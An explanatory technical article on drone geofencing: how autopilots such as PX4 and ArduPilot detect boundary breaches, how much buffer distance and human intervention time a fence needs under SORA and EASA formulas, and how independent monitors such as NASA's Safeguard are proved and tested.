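# Geofences and human override for autonomous drones: what software boundaries can hold and how fast a person must step in

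## How a geofence works and what it means to take control

A geofence is a boundary, stored as coordinates and heights, that triggers an action when a drone nears or crosses it. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. If it is autonomous, an onboard computer flies the route while a person on the ground watches a map. Manufacturers, operating companies and regulators use geofences to keep drones away from airports and prisons, over land where they have permission to fly, or within radio range.

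Nothing physical stops a drone at a geofence. The fence holds only while the drone's estimate of its own position and the stored boundary are both correct, the software compares the two, and the aircraft can still carry out the response. If any of these fails, only a separate automatic system or a person taking control can keep the drone inside the boundary, and a person needs time to step in.

### One cycle of a working fence

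*A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) describes the usual parts of a geofenced drone system. The aircraft carries a satellite receiver, motors, a radio and an autopilot, which is the onboard computer and software that estimate position and steer. It also carries, or can look up, a database of restricted places. The operator on the ground has a control station, typically a laptop or tablet showing the map, and often a handheld controller with sticks for manual flight. The command link, a radio or network connection, carries orders to the drone and status data back.

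A cycle begins when the receiver computes latitude, longitude and height from satellite signals. PX4's *Parameter Reference*, the list of settings for a widely used open-source autopilot, gives default rates of 5 to 10 position fixes a second for u-blox receivers. The autopilot combines each fix with motion-sensor readings to estimate the aircraft's position, then checks that estimate against every stored shape and height limit. If the estimate is on the wrong side of a boundary, the software raises a flag. PX4's *GeofenceResult (UORB message)* lists separate flags for distance from home, height above home and zones drawn on the map, and a code for the action to take. Another part of the autopilot then changes the aircraft's behavior, for instance from following a route to hovering.

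A geofence compares the drone's estimated position with the boundary, and the software tolerates considerable error in that estimate. By default, a hovering PX4 drone with a valid position keeps treating it as valid until the autopilot's estimate of its horizontal error exceeds 12.5 metres (a 5-metre threshold multiplied by 2.5). The drone can therefore be several metres past the boundary while the fence is working as designed.

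### Zones, and the test for being inside one

A keep-in zone is a space the drone must stay inside, and a keep-out zone is a space it must not enter. Many flights need both, such as a keep-in zone around a farm and a keep-out zone around the farmhouse, and NASA's Safeguard system combines them in this way. Some zones are fixed, and a power plant's can stay in a database for years. Others appear at short notice or during the flight, and Vagal and colleagues give the example of a sphere around another drone. A database entry may also include permitted hours or a height limit, so an old copy can be wrong even if the outline is right. *Geofence configuration*, from the drone light show software maker Skybrush, describes a small sphere that moves along the planned path. A drone that stays outside its sphere for too long triggers the action.

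A drone is inside a circular or spherical geofence if its distance *d* from the centre is less than the radius *r*. Polygons take more computation, and the usual method is ray casting. The software draws an imaginary line from the drone in one direction and counts how many edges of the polygon it crosses. The drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

Take a U-shaped field that wraps around a yard, with corners, in metres east and north of a gate, at (0, 0), (90, 0), (90, 60), (60, 60), (60, 20), (30, 20), (30, 60) and (0, 60). A drone at (15, 40) is over the left arm of the U. A ray going east from it crosses the edges at 30, 60 and 90 metres, which makes three crossings, so the drone is inside. A drone at (45, 40) is over the yard. Its ray crosses only the edges at 60 and 90 metres, and two crossings put it outside, although the field surrounds it on three sides. For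 a drone at (*x*, *y*) and an edge from (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*₂, *y*₂), the eastward ray crosses the edge when exactly one of *y*₁ and *y*₂ is greater than *y*, and

*x* < *x*₁ + (*y* − *y*₁)(*x*₂ − *x*₁) / (*y*₂ − *y*₁).

The "exactly one" condition stops the software from counting a corner twice when the ray happens to pass through it.

Detecting a geofence violation takes little time, but the delay is not always negligible. With ordinary polygons, Vagal and colleagues measured an average detection time of 0.006 seconds in a simulator and 0.269 seconds on a cheap drone built around a Raspberry Pi. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 2.7 metres in 0.269 seconds.

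Geometry of this kind is easy to get right, but the meaning of the numbers causes more trouble, especially for height. DeltaQuad's *Geofences* warns that the height limit on its Evo drone is measured from the take-off point, not from the ground below. A drone that takes off from a hilltop with a 120-metre limit and flies over a valley 80 metres lower can be 200 metres above the ground without breaching its fence. Overlapping zones can also cause mistakes. In ArduPilot, the other large open-source autopilot, a drone that leaves one keep-in zone breaches the fence even if it is still inside another, unless the user has chosen the option that merges the zones. ArduPilot's *GeoFencing* documents this in a note that a hurried user could easily miss.

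### A real configuration

PX4's *Geofence* describes two independent kinds of boundary. One is a cylinder centred on the home position, normally the take-off point. The other is a plan of circles and polygons that the user draws on the ground station's map and uploads. Both apply in manual flight and on automatic routes, and the autopilot rejects any plan that excludes the home position.

By default, PX4 responds to a geofence breach with Hold, but the maximum radius and maximum height are both set to 0, which means off. A newly installed autopilot therefore has no boundary to trigger that response until someone enters a number. DeltaQuad's *Geofence Failsafe Trigger* lists the same defaults for the Evo.

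Even with a number entered, the ordinary fence acts only after the vehicle has crossed it, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. PX4's developers have tried two remedies. The older one predicts the drone's motion and acts before the crossing, but PX4 labels it experimental and warns that it may cause flyaways, in which the drone flies off out of control. The newer one is a second, inner boundary called the contingency geofence, with its own milder action (Hold by default). The user sets the gap between the two fences, which must leave the drone room to stop or turn. The inner fence is also off until someone enters that distance. It is part of the development version leading to release 2.0, while PX4 lists 1.18 as the current stable release.

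PX4 takes the names of the two boundaries from SORA, a risk-assessment method that many countries use to approve complex drone flights. If a drone leaves the inner boundary, it carries out a contingency procedure, such as holding its position or returning. If it also leaves the outer boundary, it carries out an emergency procedure, typically flight termination, which ends the flight immediately.

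SORA deals with containment, which means all the measures that keep a drone inside its approved space. These include a geofence, the margins around it, the operator's procedures and any independent cut-off device. Geo-awareness is weaker than a geofence because it warns the pilot about restricted airspace but doesn't have to stop the drone. If a drone has only geo-awareness, the pilot must make every correction.

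### What each breach action needs

Most autopilots offer roughly the same menu of actions. Each assumes that some part of the system is still healthy.

| Action | What the drone does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Sends a message and flies on | The command link, and a person who reacts |
| Hold | Hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings | Position estimate, motors, battery |
| Return | Flies to the home point and lands | Position estimate, stored home point, battery for the trip, a clear route |
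| Land | Comes down where it is | Motors, height control, acceptable ground below |
| Terminate | Stops the motors or sets the controls to preset positions, and may release a parachute | The cut-off itself, any parachute, and an area below without people |

Hold and Return can be no more accurate than the drone's position estimate. If PX4 detects that it has lost its position during an automatic flight, it falls back to Return if it still has a global position and a home point, Land if it has only a local estimate, and a plain descent if it has neither. If the autopilot accepts a false position as valid, it triggers none of these fallbacks, and the drone will hold at or return to the wrong place.

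An automatic return meant to enforce a geofence can also take the drone through one. The Evo flies home in a straight line, and DeltaQuad warns that it will pass through any fence in between. PX4's development version routes the returning drone around the drawn zones.

Termination depends least on the rest of the system, but does the most damage when triggered by mistake. In PX4, selecting "terminate" as the fence action therefore does not enable termination until the user also changes a separate safety setting. Skybrush has a "hard" fence that cuts the motors, and tells users never to fly with it enabled above or near people, because a badly chosen distance or delay can make a working drone fall.

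### Forms of override

An override is a human command that replaces what the autopilot is doing. The mildest is a pause, which leaves the drone hovering or circling while the operator decides what to do next. A return command sends the drone home, and PX4 lets the user assign it to a single switch. A mode change gives the drone a different task, such as landing on the spot. In manual flight, the operator steers the drone directly. The most drastic override is the kill switch, which stops the motors so that the drone falls. In PX4, the operator can reverse this within five seconds, after which the motors must go through the start procedure again.

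A pilot who takes manual control of a drone may still depend on the autopilot's position estimate. On a PX4 multicopter, moving a stick by more than 30 per cent during an automatic flight immediately gives the pilot control in Position mode, where the autopilot uses its position estimate to hold the drone in place when the pilot lets go. The software drops to Altitude mode, in which the pilot must correct for wind by eye, only if that estimate is unavailable. If the estimate is available but wrong, the pilot has to select another mode to stop the autopilot from using it.

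For most of its failsafes, PX4 first holds for a set number of seconds so that the operator can notice and step in. Moving the sticks has no effect during this pause, so the operator has to switch modes to take control.

PX4 and ArduPilot give the pilot different amounts of control after a breach. With PX4's contingency fence, the operator can take over by switching modes, though crossing the outer fence still triggers its own action. ArduPilot blocks mode changes on multicopters until the drone is back inside, does the same by default on fixed-wing aircraft, and ignores stick corrections to an aeroplane's automatic return. The stated reason is that the inputs that caused the breach should not prevent the recovery. This is sensible when the pilot made the mistake, but if the breach comes from a wrong fence coordinate or a false position, the lock keeps out the only participant who might notice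 the error. ArduPilot lets users assign a switch that turns off all fences, but the pilot must have set it up beforehand and remember it under pressure.

### Approving and supervising

Some systems, often called "human in the loop", require a person to approve each action before it happens. In others, often called "human on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The practical difference is that a slow response or a dropped link prevents the action when approval is required, whereas a slow supervisor lets it proceed. PX4's failsafe pause is a small example of supervision, since the drone waits and then goes ahead if no one intervenes.

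In nearly all geofence interventions, a person supervises the drone and steps in if needed rather than approving each action beforehand, because an aircraft in the air cannot stop and wait for permission as a computer program can. A fixed-wing drone keeps flying without orders, so it travels farther the longer its supervisor takes to step in, whereas a system that needs approval waits for an answer.

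### The steps of intervention time

Intervention time runs from the first detectable sign of trouble until the drone responds to a human command. It is the total duration of eight steps.

1. *Alert.* The software recognises the problem and raises an alarm. This can be slow by design: in its Altitude and Position modes the Evo overshoots its fence, DeltaQuad explains, because the software takes longer there to confirm the breach.
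2. *Transmission.* The alarm crosses the command link to the ground station.
3. *Noticing.* The operator sees or hears it, perhaps while watching something else.
4. *Understanding.* The operator works out whether the cause is wind, a wrong fence, a failing motor or a bad position.
5. *Deciding.* The operator chooses between, say, a pause and a return.
6. *Acting.* The operator finds the right control and uses it.
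7. *Transmission back.* The command reaches the aircraft, if the link still works.
8. *Aircraft response.* The autopilot accepts the command and the drone starts to slow, turn or descend.

The seventh step can fail without much warning. When the signal from the handheld controller stops, PX4 by default keeps flying on the last stick position for half a second before it declares the link lost, and then returns home. If the separate link to the ground station is lost, PX4 takes no action by default. On slow links, such as satellite links, it waits 120 seconds before it declares the connection lost.

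Available time starts at the same moment and ends at the last instant when a command can still prevent the breach. Suppose the first sign of trouble comes when a drone is 100 metres from its boundary, flying straight at it at 10 metres per second, and needs 20 metres to stop. The operator then has (100 − 20) / 10 = 8 seconds for all eight steps. If the first sign is the fence alarm itself, and the fence triggers only on crossing, the available time is zero. No operator can prevent that breach, and a quick reaction only limits how far past the fence the drone goes. An inner boundary creates available time, as does ArduPilot's optional warning when the drone comes within a set margin of the fence.

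Every geofence failure, whether caused by a false signal, a software fault, a wrong setting or an old map, raises the same question of when intervention time is shorter than available time.

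## How much distance and time a boundary needs

An operating company can work out before take-off how long a person will have to prevent a breach. That time depends on the drone's speed, how hard it can brake, and the buffer, which is the distance between where a problem first appears and the line the drone must not cross.

### The buffer equation

A drone heading straight for a boundary flies on at full speed until a person or a program reacts, and then it brakes. The buffer must be long enough for both, with an allowance for position errors and wind:

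*D* = *v* *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *E* + *W*

Here *D* is the buffer in metres and *v* is the drone's speed towards the boundary in metres per second. The delay *t* is the time in seconds before the drone starts to brake, which for a human response is the intervention time. The deceleration *a*, in metres per second squared, is the speed the drone loses each second. *E* is the sum of the position and map errors, and *W* is the extra distance due to wind, both in metres. A drone slowing steadily takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop and averages half its original speed while braking, which gives the braking term.

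For example, a drone flying at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) in still air and decelerating at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to brake. Adding 7 metres of fixed error brings the total to 29.5 metres, not counting the distance the drone flies during any delay before braking.

| Total delay | Distance flown during the delay | Braking and error | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s (automatic response) | 4.5 m | 29.5 m | 34 m |
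| 3 s (quick human response) | 45 m | 29.5 m | 74.5 m |
| 10 s (slow human response) | 150 m | 29.5 m | 179.5 m |

Only trials with operators can show which of the human delay figures is realistic. With either figure, the delay matters more than the braking. Doubling the deceleration would save 11.25 metres, the same as cutting the delay by three-quarters of a second.

Rearranging the equation gives the available time for a buffer of known length:

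*t* = (*D* − *v*² / (2*a*) − *E* − *W*) / *v*

At 15 metres per second, a 60-metre buffer leaves (60 − 29.5) / 15, or about 2 seconds, for everything that happens before braking. Flying more slowly gives more time, so an operator who needs 10 seconds can use the same buffer if the drone keeps to about 5 metres per second.

Infrequent position updates use up part of that time. If a new position arrives only once a second, the drone can cross a line just after one update and fly 15 metres past it before the next. In the worst case, this adds 15 metres to every buffer in the table and cuts the 2 seconds in the 60-metre buffer to 1. At five updates a second, the extra distance is 3 metres. An autopilot can use its motion sensors to estimate its position between satellite fixes, but the operator's map shows only the positions received over the command link.

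Over a mobile network, the delay also varies with other traffic. *Who Can Safely Wait?* (2026) notes that SORA sets no priorities among command, status and video data sharing a cell. The paper proposes a 5G scheduler that identifies which outdated update is reducing a drone's safety margin fastest. Without a scheduler like this, a buffer based on the average delay will be too short when the network is busy.

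Wind adds the most to the distance a drone needs when it blows towards the boundary. If the 15 metres per second is the drone's speed through the air, a 5-metre-per-second wind behind it makes it approach at 20 metres per second. With a 3-second delay and the same deceleration over the ground, it needs 107 metres instead of 74.5, so *W* is 32.5 metres. If the autopilot holds a set speed over the ground, *v* already includes the wind, but the drone may still brake less sharply because the wind keeps pushing it forward.

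### Cutting the motors, and aircraft that cannot stop

Flight termination also needs room, because a drone keeps moving forward after its motors stop. Ignoring drag and wind, the time to fall from height *h* is √(2*h*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). A drone flying at 15 m/s at a height of 60 metres would fall for about 3.5 seconds and travel about 52 metres forward before hitting the ground.

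That is more than twice its braking distance. With the 60-metre buffer, an operator has about 2 seconds to order a stop but almost no time to cut the motors, since the fall and the 7 metres of error use up nearly all of that distance. If the motors are cut below a height of about 11 metres, however, this drone would travel less distance before hitting the ground than it needs to brake.

A fixed-wing drone needs a different formula because it cannot brake to a hover. Its wings stop producing enough lift below a minimum speed, so it has to turn away from the boundary. The radius of a level turn is

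*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *Φ*)

where *Φ* is the bank angle, the angle at which the aircraft tilts sideways. A drone that was flying straight at the fence is flying parallel to it after a quarter of a circle, and has come one radius closer. So *r* replaces the braking term. At 15 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, *r* is about 40 metres, compared with 22.5 metres for the braking multicopter.

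A drone that reverses course also needs two turn radii of free space to one side, about 80 metres here, which it may not have in the corner of a field. Banking more steeply tightens the turn but raises the minimum flying speed. The formula leaves out the time the aircraft takes to roll into the bank.

### How regulators size the same distances

SORA turns these distances into nested spaces on a map. The present EU guidance is based on *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) by JARUS, an international group of drone regulators. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adapted that edition, and its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) includes sample formulas for sizing each space.

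In SORA, the flight geography is the space inside the inner boundary, where the drone flies normally. The contingency volume lies between the inner and outer boundaries. Beyond the outer boundary is the ground risk buffer, where a drone that has left the contingency volume should come down. By then EASA considers the operation out of control, a state whose outcome "highly relies on providence".

The width of the contingency volume is

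*S*<sub>CV</sub> = *S*<sub>GNSS</sub> + *S*<sub>Pos</sub> + *S*<sub>K</sub> + *V*₀ *t*<sub>R</sub> + *S*<sub>CM</sub>

*S*<sub>GNSS</sub> is the satellite positioning error (3 metres by default), *S*<sub>Pos</sub> the error in holding a position (3 metres) and *S*<sub>K</sub> the map error (1 metre). *V*₀ is the maximum speed the company plans to fly, and *t*<sub>R</sub> the reaction time. *S*<sub>CM</sub> is the distance for the contingency manoeuvre, such as a stop or a turn.

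For a multicopter that stops, *S*<sub>CM</sub> is *V*₀² / (2*g* tan *Θ*), where *Θ* is the angle at which it leans back to brake. This is the buffer equation's braking term, with *g* tan *Θ* as the deceleration. At 10 metres per second and 45 degrees, EASA's worked example gives a total of 3 + 3 + 1 + 10 + 5.1 = 22.1 metres. For a fixed-wing drone, *S*<sub>CM</sub> is the turn radius, and EASA's example gives a total of 195.9 metres at 30 metres per second and a 30-degree bank.

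EASA assumes a reaction time of 1 second when a person starts the manoeuvre, and allows less for a fully automatic system such as a geofence. The horizontal formula has no other term for the alarm, the command link or the autopilot's lag, so this second has to cover all eight steps of intervention. A company can replace any of the assumed values if it has evidence, but one that uses the defaults gives its operator one second of available time after the drone leaves the flight geography. The operator has more time only if they notice the problem while the drone is still inside.

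A drone that brakes more gently than EASA assumes leaves less than that second for the reaction. EASA's default lean of 45 degrees gives a deceleration of 9.81 metres per second squared, almost twice the figure in the illustration above. With EASA's defaults, a drone flying at 15 metres per second needs a contingency volume 33.5 metres wide. If it brakes at only 5 metres per second squared, that width leaves about a quarter of a second for the reaction. EASA attaches conditions to the stopping formula, including thrust of at least twice the drone's weight, which a heavily loaded drone may not meet.

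The 7 metres of fixed error is a more cautious figure, because it assumes all three errors are at their worst at the same moment. If the errors were independent, a statistician might combine them as √(3² + 3² + 1²), or 4.4 metres. At 15 metres per second, a drone covers the 2.6-metre difference in less than 0.2 seconds, which is too little to make up for an optimistic reaction time.

EASA calculates the height margin in a similar way. For a multicopter at 10 metres per second, it adds 1 metre for error in a barometric height reading, 7 metres for a one-second reaction during a 45-degree climb, and 5.1 metres for the height the drone gains as it slows down. With a flight geography 100 metres high, the contingency volume reaches 113.1 metres. Here EASA also advises companies to consider the delay of any outside service that carries their commands.

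Applicants should do these calculations themselves rather than copy a result. EASA's sample form lists 34.5 metres as the horizontal contingency volume for a 10-metre-per-second multicopter, but the form's own inputs give 19.6 metres.

The ground risk buffer depends on how the flight ends. In the table, *H* is the height of the top of the contingency volume and *CD* is the drone's largest dimension.

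| How the flight ends | Width of the ground risk buffer | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified "1:1" rule | *H* + *CD*/2 | 113.85 m (multicopter, 10 m/s) |
| Multicopter falls with motors off | *V*₀ √(2*H*/*g*) + *CD*/2 | 48.77 m (same multicopter) |
| Parachute | *V*₀ × opening time + wind speed × *H* / descent rate | None |
| Fixed-wing drone glides with power off | Glide ratio × *H* | 2,990.4 m (30 m/s, glide ratio 20) |
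| Fixed-wing drone with controls set to prevent gliding | *H* + *CD*/2 | 151.02 m (same aircraft) |

An efficient fixed-wing drone has a high glide ratio, which is the distance it glides forward for each metre it descends. Switching off its engine does little to contain it, since it can still glide for kilometres. In EASA's example, the glide distance shrinks by a factor of about 20 when the termination system also sets the control surfaces to stop the glide.

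A parachute can make the buffer longer too. Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second, 60 metres up, in an 8-metre-per-second wind. Its parachute takes 1 second to open and then lowers it at 5 metres per second. The drone flies 15 metres while the parachute opens and drifts 96 metres on the way down. The total, 111 metres, is about twice as far as it would have travelled in a plain fall, though it lands much more gently.

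None of these formulas has a term for human delay. The calculation for a falling multicopter assumes the motors stop the instant the drone reaches the outer edge of the contingency volume. If a person has to press the switch and takes 3 seconds, the drone in EASA's example travels another 30 metres and lands well outside its 48.77-metre buffer. The 1:1 rule happens to leave more time because its buffer is 65 metres wider, which gives the same drone about 6.5 seconds before it must start to fall.

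Only the parachute formula includes wind. For flights that need more than the lowest level of containment, EASA asks companies to account for wind, system delays and probable single failures when they size the ground risk buffer, but it doesn't give a formula for combining them.

The width of these margins can decide whether a site is usable. Suppose the multicopter from EASA's examples flies at up to 100 metres over a closed field 300 metres across. A contingency volume of 22.1 metres and a 1:1 buffer of 113.85 metres on each side leave a strip 28 metres wide for normal flight. With the falling-drone formula, the strip is 158 metres wide. The company therefore has a strong incentive to choose the falling-drone formula, which does not include time.

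National authorities use the same structure. Germany's drone platform, dipul, offers a planning tool that draws the spaces on a map, and its *Volume planner instructions* list "reaction time of the pilot" among the inputs. If a user changes a default value, the tool provides a box for explaining why and warns if the change could reduce safety, but it still calculates the result. In Britain, the UK CAA's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* requires applicants to show how they determined the size of each space. To check the figures, the regulator may also need technical details such as the turn radius and glide ratio of a fixed-wing drone.

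### A speed limit that tightens near the fence

A fixed buffer must be wide enough for the drone's highest speed, even if the drone usually approaches the edge slowly. The alternative is to set the distance first and limit the speed to suit it. *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, by Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues at NASA and the National Institute of Aerospace, describes a method that does this. It limits the closure rate *c*, the part of the drone's velocity directed towards the nearest edge of the fence. A drone flying parallel to the fence has a closure rate of zero at any speed. One flying at 15 metres per second, at 30 degrees to the fence, has a closure rate of 7.5 metres per second.

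The method needs a warning by the time the drone is this far from the fence:

*d** = *c* Δ*p* + 2*σ* + *c*² / (2*a*)

Δ*p* is the time between position updates and *σ* is the standard deviation of the position error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the drone will be more than 2*σ* closer to the fence than estimated about 2 per cent of the time. Solving for *c* gives the highest permitted closure rate at distance *d*:

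*c** = −*a* Δ*p* + √(*a*² Δ*p*² + 2*a*(*d* − 2*σ*))

The table uses this formula with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and 2*σ* equal to 3 metres. In the last column, Δ*p* also includes a three-second human response, which is not part of NASA's formula. All speeds are illustrative.

| Distance to fence | Five updates a second | One update a second | Five updates a second and a 3 s human response |
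|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 22.9 m/s | 19.4 m/s | 12.7 m/s |
| 30 m | 15.5 m/s | 12.2 m/s | 6.9 m/s |
| 10 m | 7.4 m/s | 4.7 m/s | 2.1 m/s |
| 5 m | 3.6 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 3 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With automatic braking, a drone can work usefully 10 metres from a fence. If a person has to order the stop, it must creep.

Balachandran and colleagues built the limit into a filter between the pilot's commands and the flight controls. At each step, the filter predicts how the drone would respond to the commanded velocity over a short period. It then multiplies the command by the largest number between 0 and 1 that keeps the closure rate within the limit. Because the filter scales the whole command, it can also slow the drone's movement along the fence.

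The filter was tested in simulation on an inspection flight, in which a pilot circles a structure inside a keep-out zone. A simple control program with added noise stood in for the human pilot. The drone entered the keep-out zone in several places without the filter and never with it. The result was the same for a zone with an inward corner. The simulated drone flew at roughly walking pace, so the test provides little evidence about fast flight.

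Balachandran and colleagues used proof-checking software to show that the speed limit keeps a drone away from a fence edge, but only when update intervals and position errors are negligible. The filter does not account for sensor errors or disturbances such as gusts, and it depends on an accurate model of how the drone responds. For fixed-wing drones, the calculation must use turn radius instead of stopping distance.

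The filter removes human reaction time from the calculation. A pilot who pushes the stick towards the fence doesn't need to notice the mistake, because the drone slows anyway. But the filter can correct only the commands that pass through it, so reducing the pilot's command may not help if a failing motor or a false position reading sends the drone towards the fence.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

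All these formulas assume the drone's speed stays constant during the delay, but a malfunctioning drone may be speeding up. If the 15-metre-per-second drone accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a 3-second delay, it covers 54 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs a buffer of 105 metres instead of 74.5.

They also put a limit on the position error. EASA's default errors add up to 7 metres, well below the 12.5-metre error at which PX4 by default rejects a hovering drone's position. Someone who sends false satellite signals can make the error far larger without raising the autopilot's estimate of it. No reasonable value of *E* covers that case, and a wider buffer helps only if some other sign reveals the false position in time.

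Using a single number for human delay is the most doubtful simplification. Suppose an operator responds in 3 seconds nine times out of ten, but takes 30 seconds the tenth time because they are busy with another aircraft. The average is 5.7 seconds, which gives the illustrative drone a buffer of 115 metres. That is more than enough for the nine quick responses, but the slow one needs 479.5 metres. A company would have to size the buffer for the slowest response it must cover and show that slower ones are rare enough to accept.

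A reaction time of 1 second starts only when the operator notices the problem. If the fault raises no alarm, or the command link has failed, the delay has no upper limit, and neither does the buffer needed to cover it. Containment then depends on a device that can detect the breach and end the flight without waiting for a command.

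## Proofs and tests of geofence software

Most drones carry no such device. Their geofence is a set of functions inside the autopilot that use the same processor, operating system and sensors, so a fault that stops the autopilot also stops the fence (Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues at NASA, 2018, *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*). Most of these fences also rely on satellite positioning alone, and buildings can block or reflect the signals.

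An operator can do little when the whole system stops responding. In August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone, became unresponsive to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Certifying an entire autopilot to airliner standards would make most drones too expensive. The simplex architecture avoids this expense by adding a second system that limits what the autopilot can do and is small enough to certify at a reasonable cost. The autopilot may then contain faults, provided the small system detects when the drone is about to break a limit and can override the autopilot.

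Designs of this kind are called runtime assurance. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) sorts them by how they intervene. A filtering system makes small changes to the controller's commands, as NASA's speed limit near a fence does. A switching system replaces the commands with a prepared manoeuvre and returns control once the danger has passed. A latched system keeps control until the aircraft meets a set condition, much as ArduPilot blocks mode changes until a multicopter is back inside its fence.

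Hobbs and colleagues, most of them at or working with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, were planning a flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. Showing that such a controller is safe through flight hours alone could take hundreds of billions of hours, so their plan puts a filter around the network to enforce a geofence and prevent collisions. If the aircraft still leaves a restricted range of speeds and attitudes, its own safety trips disconnect the experimental system. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time, and the restricted range leaves that pilot room to recover. A drone operator is on the ground and usually doesn't have that room.

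The hazard analysis also applies to the monitor. A control action can be unsafe if it is taken in the wrong situation, is not taken when needed, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. For example, cutting the motors of a healthy drone over a crowd is as serious a failure as missing a breach.

### Safeguard

NASA's Safeguard is the most fully documented geofence monitor. It is a separate box with its own sensors, processor and software, and it can be attached to almost any small or midsize drone. Before a flight, the operator loads one keep-in zone and any number of keep-out zones within it. Each zone is a polygon with a floor and a ceiling.

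Safeguard sets three boundaries for every zone. The drone must never cross the hard boundary. The terminate boundary lies at a distance *ε* on the safe side of it, where *ε* is the farthest the drone could travel after losing power. If Safeguard ends the flight there, the drone should hit the ground before it reaches the hard boundary. The warning boundary lies farther back, at a distance that depends on *ε* times *ρ*, a factor greater than 1 that the operator can adjust. Because a faster drone travels farther after a power cut, Safeguard recalculates the terminate and warning boundaries throughout the flight.

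The box has two outputs. The warning signal normally goes to the autopilot, which can then stop or turn the drone. The termination signal goes to a separate mechanism that cuts the power or releases a parachute, so termination still works if the autopilot has failed.

A rough calculation shows how little time the warning can give an operator. Ignoring drag and wind, a drone 30 metres up takes about 2.5 seconds to fall, so at 8 metres per second *ε* is about 20 metres. If *ρ* is 2, the warning comes 40 metres from the hard boundary, and the drone has 20 metres left before Safeguard ends the flight. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 6.4 metres, which leaves 1.7 seconds between the warning and the start of braking. To give an operator 10 seconds, *ρ* would have to be more than 5, and the warning would come over 100 metres from the boundary.

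An autopilot can respond within 1.7 seconds, but few operators could. NASA's criteria for a reliable geofence require that, where a pilot has to act, the alert come early enough to allow for transmission, display and human response. An operator who sets a small *ρ* to fly close to the fence is in effect relying on the autopilot to respond.

Safeguard calculates its position with a better satellite receiver than most drones have, along with motion sensors and an altimeter. A second receiver provides a backup if the first fails, but both depend on the same satellites. For places where GPS is poor, NASA added a Locata network of small ground transmitters, which removes this shared dependence only at sites where the transmitters have been installed. Dill and colleagues note that a drone with good sensors could run Safeguard's functions on its own computer, but Safeguard would then be less independent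 of the drone.

The other input is the boundary data, which NASA handles under the rules for airliner navigation databases. The supplier must provide evidence of the data's accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. The assurance level is the degree of confidence that the data has not been corrupted in storage or transmission, and NASA assumed the strictest of three levels. Traceability means that an auditor can follow every change back to the originator. People who draw a fence on a tablet in the field rarely produce comparable evidence.

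### What NASA proved, and for which numbers

Deciding whether a point lies inside a polygon takes only a few lines of code, but awkward shapes can produce wrong answers. Safeguard uses two methods, ray casting and the winding number. The winding number is the net number of full turns an observer at the drone's position would make while watching someone walk once around the boundary. It is one if the drone is inside the polygon and zero if it is outside. *SAFEGUARD* (Young, Dill and colleagues, 2017) reports that writing the methods out formally exposed problem geometries that the team could then handle.

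The team specified Safeguard's main functions in the Prototype Verification System, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof constructed by a person. They proved many of the core parts correct, including the one that decides whether a ray crosses an edge, but they did not prove the whole ray-casting method. Dill and colleagues expect that to be about as hard as proving the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. A computer-checked proof of that theorem exists, but it is long.

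These proofs hold for real numbers with unlimited digits. A flight computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it must round its results. Near 100 degrees of longitude, consecutive 32-bit numbers are about 0.85 metres apart at the equator, while 64-bit numbers are a few millionths of a millimetre apart.

The team checked that rounding did no practical harm by running the formal specification and the code side by side on 500 polygons with 200 test points each, or 100,000 points in total. Where the two disagreed on whether a point was inside a polygon, the team checked that the point lay very close to an edge. This is good evidence but not a proof. The link between specification and code also rests partly on people reading both, which the team made easier by giving matching functions the same names. The software also went through NASA's process for mission-critical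 uncrewed spacecraft, which includes documentation, risk assessment and extensive testing.

A proof of the boundary test shows only that the software correctly decides whether a given position is inside a given polygon. If the position is 50 metres off, or someone typed a corner wrongly, the drone can be in the wrong place even though the proof holds. The proof also doesn't show that *ε* is large enough. Wind can carry a falling drone farther than expected, and in 2017 Young and colleagues were still considering whether to assume the worst forecast wind or forbid take-off when the wind exceeds a limit. The processor must also finish each check on time, and the cut-off must work when the signal arrives.

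Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) argue in *DesCert* that a complete safety argument must cover the requirements, the design, the code and the underlying platform, including the hardware, the communication network and the software libraries. They applied their tools to ArduPilot's Advanced Fail Safe module for multicopters, which has requirements for boundary breaches, low battery, lost GPS and lost communication. They wrote these requirements in a restricted language precise enough for a computer to analyse, then generated tests from them and checked the requirements with a program that searches a model for states that break a rule.

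The emphasis on requirements is justified. PX4's ordinary fence acts only after the drone has crossed it, so even if the code were proven to meet that requirement, the drone would still breach the fence every time the action triggered.

A formal description can also serve as the monitor during flight. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) specifies a four-cornered geofence for an autonomous aircraft this way. The monitor reads positions, speeds and accuracy estimates and raises a trigger when the aircraft violates an edge. Such a specification is easier to review than fence code scattered through an autopilot, but it depends on the same measurements.

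### What the flights covered

In one series of tests over the Langley campus, NASA repeatedly flew an eight-rotor drone across the edge of a rectangular keep-in zone. Safeguard was not connected to any other system and only recorded its outputs. Young and colleagues found no false alarms or missed detections. The warnings came farther from the edge when the drone approached faster, as designed.

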